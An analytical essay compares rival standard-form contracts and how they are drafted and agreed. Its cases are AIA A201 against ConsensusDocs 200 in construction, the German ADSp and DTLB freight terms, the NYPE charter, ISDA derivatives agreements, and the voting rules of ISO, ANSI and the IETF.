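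Not everyone on the contractors' side shared AGC's view of the text. Stephen Phillips, the lawyer who wrote the *Professional Roofing* article, thought the 2007 A201 was less friendly to contractors than the 1997 edition but still fair and reasonably balanced. He also thought the AIA's subcontract was far better for roofers than the ones general contractors drafted for themselves.

### What the two texts do differently

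The closest equivalent to A201 is ConsensusDocs 200, which puts the agreement and the general conditions in one document. *Who's Ox Is Being Gored?* (Stein and Wietecha, 2008), written for a debate among construction lawyers, provides the most detailed comparison. Steven Stein edited the AIA's digest of court cases on its forms, so he had an interest in their continued use, and the AIA hosts the paper on its website. The paper's clause references are useful because readers can check them against other comparisons, but Stein and Wietecha's view of which form is fairer deserves more caution.

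#### The architect's role

Under the 2007 A201, the architect runs the contract from day to day. The architect visits the site, rejects defective work, approves the contractor's submittals, prepares change orders and certifies payments. The owner and contractor are supposed to communicate through the architect. ConsensusDocs 200 gives most of these tasks to the owner. The architect still certifies payment applications and advises the owner, but the contractor deals with the owner directly.

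Contractors benefit because they need fewer approvals from a third party. Architects lose authority and perhaps some paid work. Owners gain control, which a company with its own construction department may welcome, but a school board building its first gymnasium would have to decide for itself whether to accept the contractor's submittals.

Stein and Wietecha expect owners to feel the architect's absence most. They also observe that people tend to use unmodified forms on smaller projects, where the parties are less sophisticated. The owners most likely to sign ConsensusDocs 200 unmodified may therefore be the least prepared for the work it gives them. The owners' groups in the coalition included administrators of state buildings and the Construction Users Roundtable, whose president managed contracts at General Electric. Their support is better evidence of what large, frequent builders want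 than of what suits a first-time owner.

In *The New AIA and ConcensusDocs*, Justin Weisberg worries about public safety. He is a lawyer and engineer who sat on the committee that writes the engineers' own standard contracts. He cites a walkway collapse that killed over 100 people after an engineer failed to reject a contractor's change to its support rods. The case shows how much design review matters, but that review failed even with an engineer involved. ConsensusDocs also keeps the architect as an adviser on submittals, so Weisberg goes too far when he writes of completely removing the designer from construction. The paper's publisher, Victor O. Schinnerer, insures designers against liability and is one of the two insurance companies at the AIA committee's meetings.

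#### First decisions on disputes

If a contractor claims extra money because the drawings were wrong, under the 2007 A201 the architect who made them decides the claim first, unless the parties named another "initial decision maker" when they signed. The owner also pays the architect. Either side can take the decision to mediation and then to arbitration or court. But if one party demands that the other file for mediation and the other misses the deadline, the decision stands.

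ConsensusDocs 200 has no first decision by a third party. Seyfarth Shaw's *A Comparison of the New ConsensusDOCS and AIA Construction Forms* (2008) sets out the steps:

1. Representatives of the owner and contractor discuss the dispute for up to five business days.
2. Senior executives then meet within another five business days.
3. If the dispute is still open 15 days after the first discussion, it goes to mediation or to another procedure that the parties chose in the contract, such as a neutral expert or a review board.
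4. Arbitration or litigation follows if that fails.

The contractor gains most, because it no longer has to persuade someone the owner pays. If the architect would have rejected a weak claim, the owner loses a quick answer from someone who knows the design. Executives on both sides also have to spend time on the dispute.

#### Indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. In both forms the contractor indemnifies the owner for injuries and property damage to the extent that the contractor's side was negligent. ConsensusDocs 200 adds a matching promise from the owner, which also covers the architect's negligence.

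Suppose a visitor wins $1 million for an injury on site, and the contractor was 60 per cent at fault and the owner 40 per cent. If the visitor collects the whole sum from the contractor, ConsensusDocs 200 makes the owner liable to reimburse the contractor $400,000. A201 does not put this liability on the owner, so the contractor would have to rely on whatever the general law allowed. ConsensusDocs 200 also lets each party recover legal costs above its share of the fault.

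Subcontractors don't get the same treatment. The ConsensusDocs subcontract requires them to cover only their own side's negligence, which ENR reported as a great improvement on most contracts. But Stein and Wietecha found no matching promise from the contractor.

#### Insurance

Owners often want to be an "additional insured" on the contractor's liability policy, so that the contractor's insurer also protects them. The 1997 A201 barred owners from requiring this. The 2007 edition required the contractor to name the owner, the architect and the architect's consultants as additional insureds. ConsensusDocs 200 makes it optional, and an owner who asks for it pays any extra cost. The clauses cited by both Weisberg and Stein and Wietecha show a clear difference between the two forms, although Seyfarth Shaw listed additional insureds among the terms that did not differ materially.

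Owners and architects benefit from the AIA's version, and contractors from ConsensusDocs. The difference in cost may be small, since a contractor who has to buy the coverage can add its price to the bid. An owner who doesn't know to ask for the coverage is worse off under ConsensusDocs, because the printed form no longer provides for it.

#### Money during the job

Several other differences affect when a contractor gets paid and how easily it can prove its claims.

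| Term | A201 (2007) | ConsensusDocs 200 | Who gains from the ConsensusDocs version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the owner can pay | Before work starts, then only in three situations | Before work starts and whenever the contractor asks in writing | Contractor |
| Disputed price of a change | Architect sets an interim amount | Owner pays half of the contractor's estimate | Usually the contractor |
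| Money the owner holds back from each payment | Owner may keep holding back the same percentage | Owner holds back nothing more once the work is half done | Contractor |
| Checking that subcontractors get paid | Owner may ask for proof and sometimes pay by joint cheque | No such power | Contractor, at subcontractors' expense |
| Meaning of "overhead" | Undefined | Defined | Owner, who can resist inflated claims |
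| Deadline for old claims | No later than ten years after completion | Whatever state law allows | Owner, in states that allow longer |

Most of these differences favour the contractor, but a term that favours the contractor isn't always partisan. Weisberg's comparison shows that the engineers' standard contract, whose text contractors did not control, also stops the owner from holding back more money after the halfway point.

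The rule on disputed changes can also work against a contractor. If the contractor estimates $80,000 for extra work, the owner must pay $40,000 while they argue. An architect who valued the work at $60,000 would have awarded more. Under the rule, the contractor's payment doesn't depend on the architect, but the contractor is tempted to estimate high.

The new form kept some of the AIA's older terms. Seyfarth Shaw notes that ConsensusDocs essentially adopted the AIA's 1997 approach to errors in the drawings, under which a contractor is liable only if it knowingly fails to report a problem it recognised. The AIA's 2007 A201 extends this liability to errors that somebody "made known" to the contractor.

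### Whose consensus?

The name ConsensusDocs implied that the AIA's forms lacked a consensus, and Stein and Wietecha tried to show that the new forms lacked one too. They listed 21 endorsing bodies. Judging by their names, 14 represented contractors or subcontractors, three owners, and two the surety industry, which guarantees contractors' work. None was primarily an architects' or engineers' body. The engineers' contract committee was taking part as an observer and was not yet ready to endorse anything, according to ENR.

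The 14 groups had different interests, however, because 12 of them represented subcontractors and specialist trades, who constantly argue with general contractors about money. Collette Nelson of the American Subcontractors Association said that each group "had an equal voice at the table", and the subcontract provides some evidence of this. AGC's previous form had a "pay-if-paid" clause, under which a subcontractor gets nothing if the owner never pays the contractor. AGC gave up that clause in the joint form, so the subcontractor keeps its right to payment whether or not the owner pays.

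Owners bargained too, and AGC did not get its way on everything. Under ConsensusDocs 200, both sides give up claims for indirect losses, such as the income lost when a hotel opens a month late, but the owner may still collect a daily sum for lateness if the contract sets one. AGC complained that the daily sum already compensates the owner for lost income, so the contractor gives up more. The Construction Owners Association of America replied that owners' losses are usually far larger and that the daily sum makes the bargain fair. The joint text kept the daily sum.

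Stein and Wietecha's strongest evidence against the coalition is that 207 of the 279 numbered provisions in ConsensusDocs 200 were copied word for word from AGC's earlier form. Another 18 had only trivial changes, 23 had substantial ones and 31 were new. Stein and Wietecha judged that most of the revisions made the text still more favourable to contractors. The other members may have read the old clauses and found them acceptable, so the copying doesn't prove that they had no influence. But whoever supplies the first draft has an advantage, because someone has to argue for every change.

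They also pointed out that several endorsers had published their own recommended changes alongside the joint text, which made the endorsements "somewhat qualified". AGC has since defended the practice in general terms, writing that "Consensus doesn't mean unanimity" and that letting each organisation publish comments in a shared Guidebook helped make consensus possible. AGC has been the most active commenter. Members publish their specific revisions on their own websites.

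AGC's own example of such a revision would restore the pay-if-paid clause to the subcontract. A general contractor could therefore use the jointly drafted form while undoing one of its main concessions. Published changes are easy to spot, but a subcontractor could then infer little from the association's endorsement about the terms it will be offered.

Stein and Wietecha concluded that neither family had a true consensus and that opposing interests could achieve compromise at best. The two families differ under ISO's weaker test, which depends on whether there is sustained opposition. The 2007 A201 fails because the main contractors' association opposed the text on substantial points. ConsensusDocs comes closer to passing, but partly because the architects didn't take part. If the AIA had joined, it would probably have fought the reduction of the architect's role, and the coalition would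 have had to change the text or overrule the AIA.

The AIA had consulted AGC, subcontractors and owners for years. After the 1997 edition, the American Bar Association's construction forum created a division to give owners a greater role in the AIA's revisions. The AIA could reasonably say that it listened to a wider range of people than a coalition without architects, although it could not offer any of the people it consulted a vote.

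### What a century of case law was worth

Courts had been interpreting the AIA's wording for more than a century, which gave it a large learning benefit. By 2008, the digest that Stein edited cross-referenced about 5,270 cases by clause. A lawyer who wanted to know whether a late notice defeats a claim could look up how judges had treated the notice clause. Stein and Wietecha add that the AIA revises its text in response to court decisions, and that courts had not interpreted the AGC forms from which ConsensusDocs descended.

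The total overstates the advantage. At least one case cannot concern an AIA form, because it dates from 1886, two years before the Uniform Contract. In 2006 courts ruled directly on AIA clauses in 15 cases and on similar wording in nine more. An old ruling also helps only if the wording survives, and the AIA changed more than 100 sections in 2007. For example, there were no rulings on the new initial decision maker.

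ConsensusDocs has presented the lack of case law on its forms as a strength, advertising in slides that there are no reported litigated cases. Clear and fair drafting could explain this, but so could a small number of users, or disputes that end in settlement or private arbitration. Distinguishing these explanations would require the number of disputes per thousand contracts for each form, which neither publisher's figures include.

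### Who uses which form

There appear to be no independent figures for the two families' market shares. The figures in circulation come from the publishers or their supporters:

- AIA Contract Documents claims use in more than $1 trillion of construction projects.
- ConsensusDocs claims more than 3,000 subscribers and over $40 billion in contracts. Its director said in NASBP (2017), an article by one of the member associations, that subscriptions had quadrupled in ten years.

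Neither claim specifies the period it covers, so the 25-to-1 ratio between the dollar figures may not reflect how much more popular the AIA's forms are. It is also unclear what should count as use. Stein and Wietecha write that parties on medium-sized projects usually modify the forms and that most large projects don't use standard forms at all.

The AIA surveyed architects, contractors, owners and lawyers six months after the 2007 update. Building Design+Construction's *Nine out ten respondents AIA survey call its contract documents widely accepted* reports that 89 per cent agreed the documents were widely accepted. The survey measured reputation, not use, and the AIA had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, the survey gives no sign that AGC's refusal to endorse the forms had quickly ruined their standing.

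Later descriptions also suggest that the AIA kept its lead. Construction Executive's *ConsensusDocs vs. AIA*, which compares ConsensusDocs with the 2017 A201, calls the AIA's documents the long-standing default and ConsensusDocs "fast becoming a reasonable option". AGC's *Comparison ConsensusDocs DBIA and AIA Design Build Contract Documents* (2016) says that comparisons typically treat both families as the most used.

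The AIA probably benefited because owners on traditional projects hire the architect first. The architect designs the building before contractors bid for it, so by then the owner may already have signed an AIA agreement with the architect. That agreement fits A201, in which the architect approves submittals and handles communications, but it conflicts with ConsensusDocs 200. Stein and Wietecha warned that owners who mixed the two families could end up in a legal "quagmire". A contractor that prefers ConsensusDocs therefore has to ask the owner to change more than one contract.

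The AIA can also move its users from one edition to the next by withdrawing the old one. After releasing the 2007 edition, it gave them 18 months to stop using the 1997 documents. AGC's *1997 AIA Documents Expire May 31* (2009) told contractors to use the deadline to switch to ConsensusDocs. The timing was sensible, because they had to learn a new text anyway. The AIA later prepared to end support for the 2007 documents in October 2018, and JD Supra's *AIA Changes* reported that many firms were still using them as that date approached. Their slowness suggests that switching takes effort even when the new edition comes from the same publisher.

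### How both sides changed

The coalition grew and brought in some of the people it had lacked. By its first full revision in 2011, it had more than 30 members, including the Construction Specifications Institute. ACHR News' *ConsensusDOCS Releases New and Updated Contract Documents for Construction Industry* (2011) reported more input from design professionals, including the general counsel of the engineers' contract committee. ConsensusDocs says it now has over 40 member associations. A larger membership makes the coalition's claim to represent the industry more credible, but it doesn't show whether architects have much influence on the text.

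The AIA began work on its next edition in 2013. Throughout 2014, its committee held open discussions with contractors around the country, usually two or three hours long, and asked which terms they wanted to change. More than 100 volunteers from the American Bar Association's construction forum and other parts of the industry then reviewed drafts. Cobleigh reports that they sent over 1,200 comments on A201 alone, in three rounds, though architects still approved the final text.

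The 2017 A201 moved towards AGC's position on two of the points that had divided AGC and the AIA. It lets the owner and contractor communicate directly as long as the owner keeps the architect informed, according to Gentry Locke's *ALFA AIA 2017 Changes Webinar* (2019). It also forbids the initial decision maker to favour either side and protects that person from liability for decisions made in good faith. Seyfarth Shaw had asked in 2008 what immunity the decision maker would have.

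Competition may have encouraged these concessions, since contractors who disliked A201 now had an alternative. But the AIA had also asked contractors what they wanted, so it might have made the same changes without a rival. Law360 notes that the 2017 AIA procedure still omits ConsensusDocs' requirement that the parties meet and try to settle a dispute themselves.

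## What do freight, shipping and derivatives contracts show?

American owners and contractors still had two rival families of forms years after the contractors' association withdrew its endorsement. German freight forwarders and their customers also split over a shared text, but they agreed on a new one just over a year later.

A freight forwarder organises transport for a company with goods to send, known as the shipper, and often carries or stores the goods as well. German forwarders regularly use the *Allgemeine Deutsche Spediteurbedingungen* (ADSp), the trade's general terms. *Jahresbericht 2015* (2015), the annual report of the forwarders' association DSLV, says forwarders and shippers had jointly recommended the ADSp for 90 years. The 2003 preamble, reproduced in Intex Paketdienst's *Allgemeine Deutsche Spediteurbedingungen* (2003), lists the bodies recommending the terms as the associations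 of forwarders, industry, wholesalers and retailers, and the national body of the chambers of commerce (DIHK). The recommendation was not binding, so any forwarder and shipper could agree different terms.

### The clauses that divided forwarders and shippers

By 2015 the law had changed and courts had issued new rulings, so the 2003 text needed revision. The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to ÖVZ's *DSLV to design new forwarding conditions without shippers associations* (2015). Jüngst reported in the transport trade press that the talks failed mainly over liability, price and fixed standards of service (*Gemeinschaftswerk in Scherben*, 2015).

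The shippers wanted the ADSp to require certified quality standards, emergency plans and monitoring systems. DSLV objected that these requirements went far beyond the German Commercial Code and that many of its own members could not have used the terms. The shippers also wanted all-in prices, which would have prevented a forwarder from charging for the extra work when a container got stuck in a foreign port.

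Under the old ADSp, shippers accepted limits on what they could recover from forwarders, and in return forwarders had to insure what they did owe. The shippers now asked to remove limits on liability for stored goods, among other changes, and DSLV argued that forwarders could not insure the resulting risk.

DSLV's report gives only the forwarders' side. The shippers' demands were understandable, since a manufacturer whose production line stops for lack of a part may care more about an emergency plan than about a few euros per kilogram.

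In September 2015 four shippers' associations issued their own *Deutsche Transport- und Lagerbedingungen* (DTLB), or German transport and storage terms, and declared that the existing ADSp no longer had any effect. The associations represented industry, wholesale and foreign trade, retail, and transport and logistics in industry and trade. DSLV's managing director, Frank Huster, replied that the ADSp applied wherever the parties had made them part of a contract. Carsten Vyvers, a transport lawyer whom Jüngst interviewed, agreed with him. When an association withdraws its endorsement, the terms remain part of the contracts that others have signed.

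### What brought them back

On 14 December DSLV published the ADSp 2016 on its own, the first edition in 90 years without the shippers (ÖVZ, 2015). The changes favoured customers as well as forwarders. DSLV raised the basic liability for handling and storage from €5 per kilogram to 8.33 special drawing rights, an IMF unit based on several currencies, or about €10.50 at the time. It also added terms that favoured forwarders, such as a charge when a customer keeps a truck waiting too long.

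With two one-sided texts in circulation, a forwarder could refer to the ADSp in its offer and the shipper to the DTLB in its order. According to the trade paper Transport (2015), DSLV warned its members that where the two conflicted, neither might apply, in which case the Commercial Code would. The Code does not limit liability for stored goods.

Suppose a forwarder is liable for a 500 kg pallet of electronics, worth €40,000, that was ruined in its warehouse. It would owe €2,500 at the old rate, about €5,250 at the new one, and the full €40,000 under the statute.

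This danger gave forwarders a reason to want a common text, but it gave shippers almost none. Insurance probably mattered more to shippers. The DTLB had no cap for very large losses, and Vyvers pointed out that insurers cannot cover an unlimited risk and normally state a maximum in their policies. A shipper with an unlimited claim against a small, uninsured forwarder may recover less than one with a limited claim that an insurer will pay. DSLV reported that insurers were unwilling to cover liability under the DTLB. Insurers were not a party to the negotiations, but they could make a text almost unusable by refusing cover.

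DSLV also claimed that the market had ignored the DTLB and accepted the ADSp 2016 everywhere, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. By contrast, the law firm OWLAW expected the rival texts to increase legal uncertainty, in *New ADSp 2016 published* (2015). Achenbach (2016), in *Gegenüberstellung der ADSp 2016, VBGL 2015 und DTLB 2015*, described growing uncertainty on both sides of the market about which terms to use. There appear to be no figures on how many contracts used either text in 2016.

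The talks then restarted, with DIHK as moderator. It was well placed to moderate because both forwarders and shippers belong to its chambers, and it had recommended the 2003 terms but had not helped issue the DTLB. ÖVZ reported that three associations helped draft the ADSp for the first time. Two represented road hauliers and furniture movers, and the third was one of the four that had issued the DTLB. The preamble in FedEx's *German Freight Forwarders’ Standard Terms and Conditions 2017* (2017) lists eight associations that recommended the new text from 1 January 2017.

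Both sides made concessions in the ADSp 2017. DHL Freight's *Back on common ground* (2017), a forwarder's summary, describes new requirements for vehicles, drivers and load-securing equipment that came closer to the standards shippers had wanted. The liability limit for damage to goods rose from €1 million to €1.25 million. Forwarders kept a limit on free waiting time, now a flat two hours to load or unload a 40-tonne truck, but lost some of the detailed rules in their own 2016 text.

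DIHK's moderation, the insurance problem and DSLV's earlier concession on liability could each have helped produce the agreement, and their effects are hard to separate. It probably also helped that, unlike the American architects, neither side depended on selling its form. DSLV offered its text as a download.

### A charter that outlived its successors

Shipping can show whether users will leave an old text once a broader group has written a better-balanced one. In a time charter, a shipowner supplies a ship and crew for a period, and the charterer pays hire, buys the fuel and decides where the ship goes. The most widely used standard time charter for dry cargo is the New York Produce Exchange form (NYPE), named after a commodity exchange. BIMCO's *NYPE 2015 Time Charter Party Explanatory Notes* (2015) date the first edition to November 1913 and list revisions in 1921, 1931, 1946, 1981,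 1993 and 2015.

The American shipbrokers' association, ASBA, owns the copyright to the NYPE time charter party, a standard contract for hiring ships. For the 2015 edition, it worked with the Singapore Maritime Foundation and BIMCO, an international shipping association whose members include many shipowners. The three bodies held talks for three years and consulted the industry worldwide, according to BIMCO's *Major revision of NYPE time charter party* (2015). In the final year, they circulated a draft for comment and ran seminars. Fields reported in *NYPE gets a facelift* that BIMCO claimed the result was less biased than earlier versions.

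The drafters of NYPE 2015 included people from both sides of the deal. BIMCO's subcommittee had members from shipping companies, two mutual associations that serve shipowners, and Cargill, a commodity trader that charters many ships. But none of the three issuing bodies represented charterers as a group. The form was therefore drafted by a broader group than its predecessors, but only partly as a joint effort between owners and charterers.

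#### BIMCO's four labels

BIMCO traditionally used labels that recorded this difference:

| Label | Traditional meaning |
|---|---|
| Agreed | Shipowners' and charterers' organisations negotiated the form. Parties in that trade were supposed to use it and leave the printed text alone. |
| Adopted | Another shipowners' organisation negotiated the form with charterers, and BIMCO then required its own members to use it. |
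| Recommended | BIMCO thought the form suitable, often where no charterers' body existed to negotiate with. Its use was optional. |
| Approved | BIMCO judged the form acceptable. The word did not by itself tell a user who had negotiated it. |

The labels showed both who had drafted a text and how it was meant to be used. "Agreed" and "adopted" also implied more power than BIMCO could easily exercise, because its members compete for cargoes with owners who don't belong to it. BIMCO labelled the 1993 NYPE form "recommended", so even a loyal member could keep using an older edition.

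#### Why users stayed with 1946

Many charters still used the 1946 edition in 2015, 22 years after the 1993 edition came out. BIMCO described the 1946 edition that year as "arguably still the most commonly used version", and Nikaki and Soyer, two maritime law scholars, also call it the most commonly used. Neither source gives a count, and charters are private contracts, so its exact share is unknown. BIMCO's admission is more credible because it had an interest in presenting the newer editions as successful.

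Users rarely sign the 1946 text as printed. They amend or replace many of its 28 clauses and add their own "rider clauses". A company may have spent decades building up riders that fit the old clause numbers, and it can add another to deal with piracy or sanctions. The riders make the old form tolerable, so companies have less reason to switch to another.

Subletting creates a stronger network benefit. A charterer may hire the ship out to a second charterer, who may hire it out again, and each company in the middle wants the same terms in both its contracts. Suppose a ship breaks down for three days at a hire of $20,000 a day. If the last charterer's contract excuses payment for those days but the contract above it does not, the company in the middle loses $60,000. It can avoid this risk by insisting on the edition that the shipowner used.

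New wording also puts some of the learning benefit at risk. The 1993 edition required a ship "in every way fitted for ordinary cargo service". The 2015 drafters changed this to "in every way fit to be employed in the intended service", which is clearer to a modern reader. But lawyers can no longer be sure that rulings on the old phrase apply to the new one.

Newer editions of the NYPE form did not suit everyone better. In some ports a loaded ship rests safely on the bottom at low tide, which is common in the grain trades. The 1946 form covered this practice, the 1993 edition dropped the provision, and the 2015 edition restored it as an option. A grain trader who still used the 1946 form in the 1990s may have done so because it fitted the business better. Bargaining power may also have mattered, since practitioners have often regarded the old form as relatively favourable to charterers. A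 charterer with several ships to choose from would have had little reason to offer a more balanced one.

Todd (2016), writing in a maritime law journal, feared that the three years of work on NYPE 2015 might "go largely unappreciated". He also saw that users could add individual clauses from it to older forms. A count of signed NYPE 2015 forms would miss this kind of adoption. Borrowing clauses also removes much of the pressure to switch, because a company can use a new clause without giving up the form its trading partners know.

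### Why netting made a dealers' form valuable

The standard contract for privately negotiated derivatives began with dealers, who are only one side of the market. In 1985 a group of banks and securities firms that dealt in swaps founded the International Swap Dealers Association (ISDA). A company with a floating-rate loan might use a swap to exchange its changing interest payments for fixed ones. Each dealer had its own wording for such deals, and the lawyers struggled to keep up with the trading. ISDA published a code of standard terms in 1985 and its first master agreements in 1987, with major new editions in 1992 and 2002. In 1993 it changed "Swap Dealers" in its name to "Swaps and Derivatives", and many of its members use derivatives without dealing in them.

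Two parties sign the Master Agreement once and record their changes to it in a schedule. After that, each trade needs only a short confirmation. The agreement treats all the trades as a single contract, which matters most when one party becomes insolvent.

Suppose a fund has two trades with a bank. The bank owes the fund $100 million on one, and the fund owes the bank $70 million on the other. If the bank fails, the Master Agreement lets the fund end both trades and reduce them to one claim for $30 million. This is called close-out netting. Without it, a liquidator might demand the full $70 million and leave the fund to claim its $100 million alongside the other creditors. If those creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, the difference is large:

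- With netting, the fund receives $6 million.
- Without netting, it pays $70 million and receives $20 million, so it is $50 million out of pocket.

A contract cannot guarantee this result, because the insolvency law of the failed party's country may override it. ISDA therefore commissions legal opinions, country by country, on whether netting under its Master Agreement would hold. It has also lobbied governments to pass laws that protect netting.

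In the mid-1990s these opinions became financially valuable even to banks that never expected a counterparty to fail. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, decided that banks could hold capital against their net exposure if they had written and reasoned legal opinions that the netting was enforceable. At $8 of capital for every $100 of exposure, a bank would need $8 million for a gross exposure of $100 million, but $2.4 million for a net exposure of $30 million.

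A bank that used ISDA's master agreement could share the cost of legal opinions with the whole industry, instead of paying for its own in every country where it had counterparties. This gave the form an advantage that did not depend on how well it was drafted or whether the other side consented. Dealers also had bargaining power, since a company that wanted a swap usually had to get it from one of them. However, the schedule left customers more room to negotiate than a take-it-or-leave-it form would have.

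Regulators also helped to remove one of the harsher terms. The 1992 agreement let the parties choose a method under which a party in default received nothing, even if the closed-out trades left the other side owing it money. The Basel capital rules did not recognise netting under contracts with such a clause, which gave dealers their own reason to prefer the fairer term. ISDA left the option out of the 2002 edition.

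### The waiting period that investment managers resisted

The right to end trades immediately protects each user of the form, but it can make a bank's failure much worse. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its counterparties terminated huge numbers of derivatives contracts. Regulators wanted a short delay, or stay, on termination so that they could move a failing bank's contracts to a sound institution. A country could impose a stay by law, but a foreign court might not apply it to a contract governed by English or New York law. The parties could avoid this problem by agreeing to the stay in their contract.

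ISDA could already amend many contracts at once through a protocol. A firm that signs one amends its contracts with every other firm that signs, so 18 signatures can replace separate negotiations between the 153 possible pairs of 18 banks. In November 2014 ISDA published the Resolution Stay Protocol, and 18 of the world's largest banks signed it under pressure from their regulators. Under its terms, a failing bank's counterparty would usually have to wait up to about two days before it could terminate their contracts because of the failure. It would lose that right if the authorities successfully transferred the contracts in that time.

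Most investment managers refused to sign. They argued that their duty to pension funds and other clients did not let them give up a valuable right for nothing. They also objected that regulators were using a private contract to make a change that should go through public rulemaking. The large banks and their supervisors had driven the project, and the managers would bear part of the cost.

The network benefits that let a coalition spread an ordinary form did not help the banks here. A fund might well benefit if everyone else waited during a bank failure, but it would do better still by keeping its own right to leave, so its best choice was not to sign, however many others did.

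Regulators changed that choice by writing rules for the banks. Britain, Germany, Japan and Switzerland were among the countries that acted before the United States, where the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies completed their rules in 2017. The American rules required the largest banks to include the stay terms in their contracts, with compliance dates staged from January 2019 to January 2020. A fund could still refuse the terms, but it could then no longer make new trades of the covered kinds with those banks. The rules also resolved much of the objection about duty to clients, because a manager who accepted the stay now kept access to the main dealers in return.

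In July 2018, ISDA published a protocol for the American rules that met several of the managers' concerns. A fund that signed it changed its contracts only with the banks that the rules covered. The protocol also specified which foreign stay regimes the fund accepted, whereas the earlier international version could add new regimes later. But a fund could not choose which of the covered banks to sign with.

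A manager could instead negotiate amendments with each bank. The regulators made this less attractive by letting the protocol include some counterparty protections that a separately negotiated amendment could not offer. Regulators accepted these more generous terms because a uniform text would apply the stay across many firms at once. The managers never won the right to keep their old exit terms, but their resistance led to a narrower protocol and an official rulemaking in which they could comment.

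## Who gets a vote, and can a committee be packed?

Investment managers could refuse ISDA's protocol because it changed only the contracts of firms that signed it. A manufacturer that loses a vote on a technical standard often has to meet the standard anyway or lose sales, because building inspectors or large customers insist on it. Control of the vote can therefore be worth a lot of money, and standards bodies have detailed rules about who votes and how many votes are enough.

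### From proposal to published standard

Until this year, ISO and IEC each had their own supplement to their shared rulebook. Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that a single edition would replace both supplements on 5 October 2026.

Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. In any committee, a country can be a participating member, which has to vote and contribute, or an observer, which can comment and attend meetings. It can also choose not to join.

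Suppose one country's standards body wants an international standard for testing ladders. It submits a proposal to an ISO or IEC committee, whose participating members usually have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four of the approving countries also nominate experts to do the work, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. ISO and IEC don't count a vote against the proposal unless the country gives a reason.

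The experts then write a draft in a working group, which works by consensus. Their countries appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity. The whole committee then receives the text as a committee draft and normally has eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and its chair judges when it has reached consensus. Under the new rules, the chair can skip this stage without a committee decision. ISO/IEC tell chairs not to do so if it could compromise consensus or quality, but the chair decides whether it could.

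Every national body can then vote on the enquiry draft for 12 weeks, including those that stayed out of the committee. ISO/IEC rely on the national bodies to gather views in their own countries, so a ladder user who dislikes the draft has to persuade a national body to raise the point. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO publishes it. Otherwise, a revised text usually goes to a six-week final vote.

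A national body that thinks the committee acted wrongly can appeal within eight weeks. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation. The committee keeps working during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

After publication, the committee must decide by a set date whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. The first date can be no more than five years away, and each confirmation can add up to 12 years. Rossi says this system, which replaces ISO's systematic review, starts in May 2027. The new rules also cancel a project that doesn't reach approval within 36 months, or 48 with an extension, so opponents may be able to defeat a draft by delaying it.

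The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives outsiders more direct rights. It accredits the organisations that write American standards and approves their texts as national standards. ANSI (2025) sets the minimum procedures these organisations must follow, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the procedures remain in effect unchanged.

Under ANSI's rules, the developer of the ladder standard must announce the project and later open the draft to public comment. If the ladder user objects, the developer must try to resolve the objection and reply in writing with its reasons. If they still disagree, the developer must tell the user about the right to appeal and send the objection and its reply to everyone on the voting committee. According to slides from an ANSI training session (2025), members may then reaffirm or change their vote, or cast one if they missed the first ballot.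 One outsider with a good argument can therefore persuade a committee to reject a draft it has already approved. On appeal, the developer must hear complaints about procedure, including whether a technical issue received a fair hearing, but it doesn't have to reconsider who was right.

### Counting votes and weighing objections

ANSI's historical test of balance is that no single interest should make up more than a third of a committee on a safety standard, or a majority of any other committee. Standards developers must consider at least three categories of interest: producers, users and a general interest.

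The test is less strict than it sounds. ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that fails the test can keep working but has to seek more members from the missing groups. A separate rule forbids any interest, person or organisation from dominating the process, but nobody has to check for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing. Developers copy the soft wording. For example, AARST (2026), which writes American radon standards, states in its September 2026 procedures that no interest "should" hold more than a third of a committee.

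ANSI lets each developer choose its own voting threshold. In its example, a majority of the committee must vote, with abstentions counted as votes, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. A committee of 40 could therefore pass a text with 14 votes in favour, if only 21 members voted and none abstained. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* describes a stricter rule for American laser safety standards. Members who have committed to review a draft form a balloting group. Three-quarters of the group must respond and two-thirds of that number must approve, so a group of 40 needs at least 20 votes in favour.

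ISO and IEC have no quota for interests, because the voters are countries. An enquiry draft or final draft must pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from other countries, may be against.

Abstentions don't count. Neither do votes against the draft that come without technical comments.

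To see what each rule can block, take a committee with 30 voting members, of whom 19 vote yes, eight vote no and three abstain. Under ANSI's example rule the draft passes, because 19 of the 27 who voted yes or no, or 70 per cent, approved it. If the 30 members are countries in an ISO committee and no other country votes, it fails. They pass the two-thirds test with the same 70 per cent, but 30 per cent of the votes are against. Small changes to the ballot can reverse the result:

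| ISO ballot | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 19 of 27 (70%) | 8 of 27 (30%) | Fails |
| Two of the eight give no technical reason | 19 of 25 (76%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | Passes |
| Ten other countries vote, nine of them yes | 19 of 27 (70%) | 9 of 37 (24%) | Passes |
| Two members switch to no, and 20 other countries vote yes | 17 of 27 (63%) | 10 of 47 (21%) | Fails |

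When only participating members vote, the two-thirds test is redundant, because a draft with no more than a quarter against has at least three-quarters in favour. The test matters when outside countries also vote, because their votes can help a draft pass the quarter test, as in the third row, but can't make up for too little support among participating members.

ANSI's limit on the seats one interest can hold almost exactly matches its example voting threshold. On a safety committee of 30, manufacturers can hold up to ten seats. If all ten vote no and the other 20 vote yes, the draft passes with exactly two-thirds. But if one of the 20 abstains, support falls to 19 of 29, just under two-thirds, and the manufacturers block the draft. On other committees of 30, they can hold up to 15 seats, which is more than enough to block a draft but five votes short of passing one.

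The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet, avoids counting votes. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so a vote would be easy to pack with supporters. Working groups instead seek "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), Pete Resnick explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. The document is informational, so it describes good practice but doesn't bind anyone.

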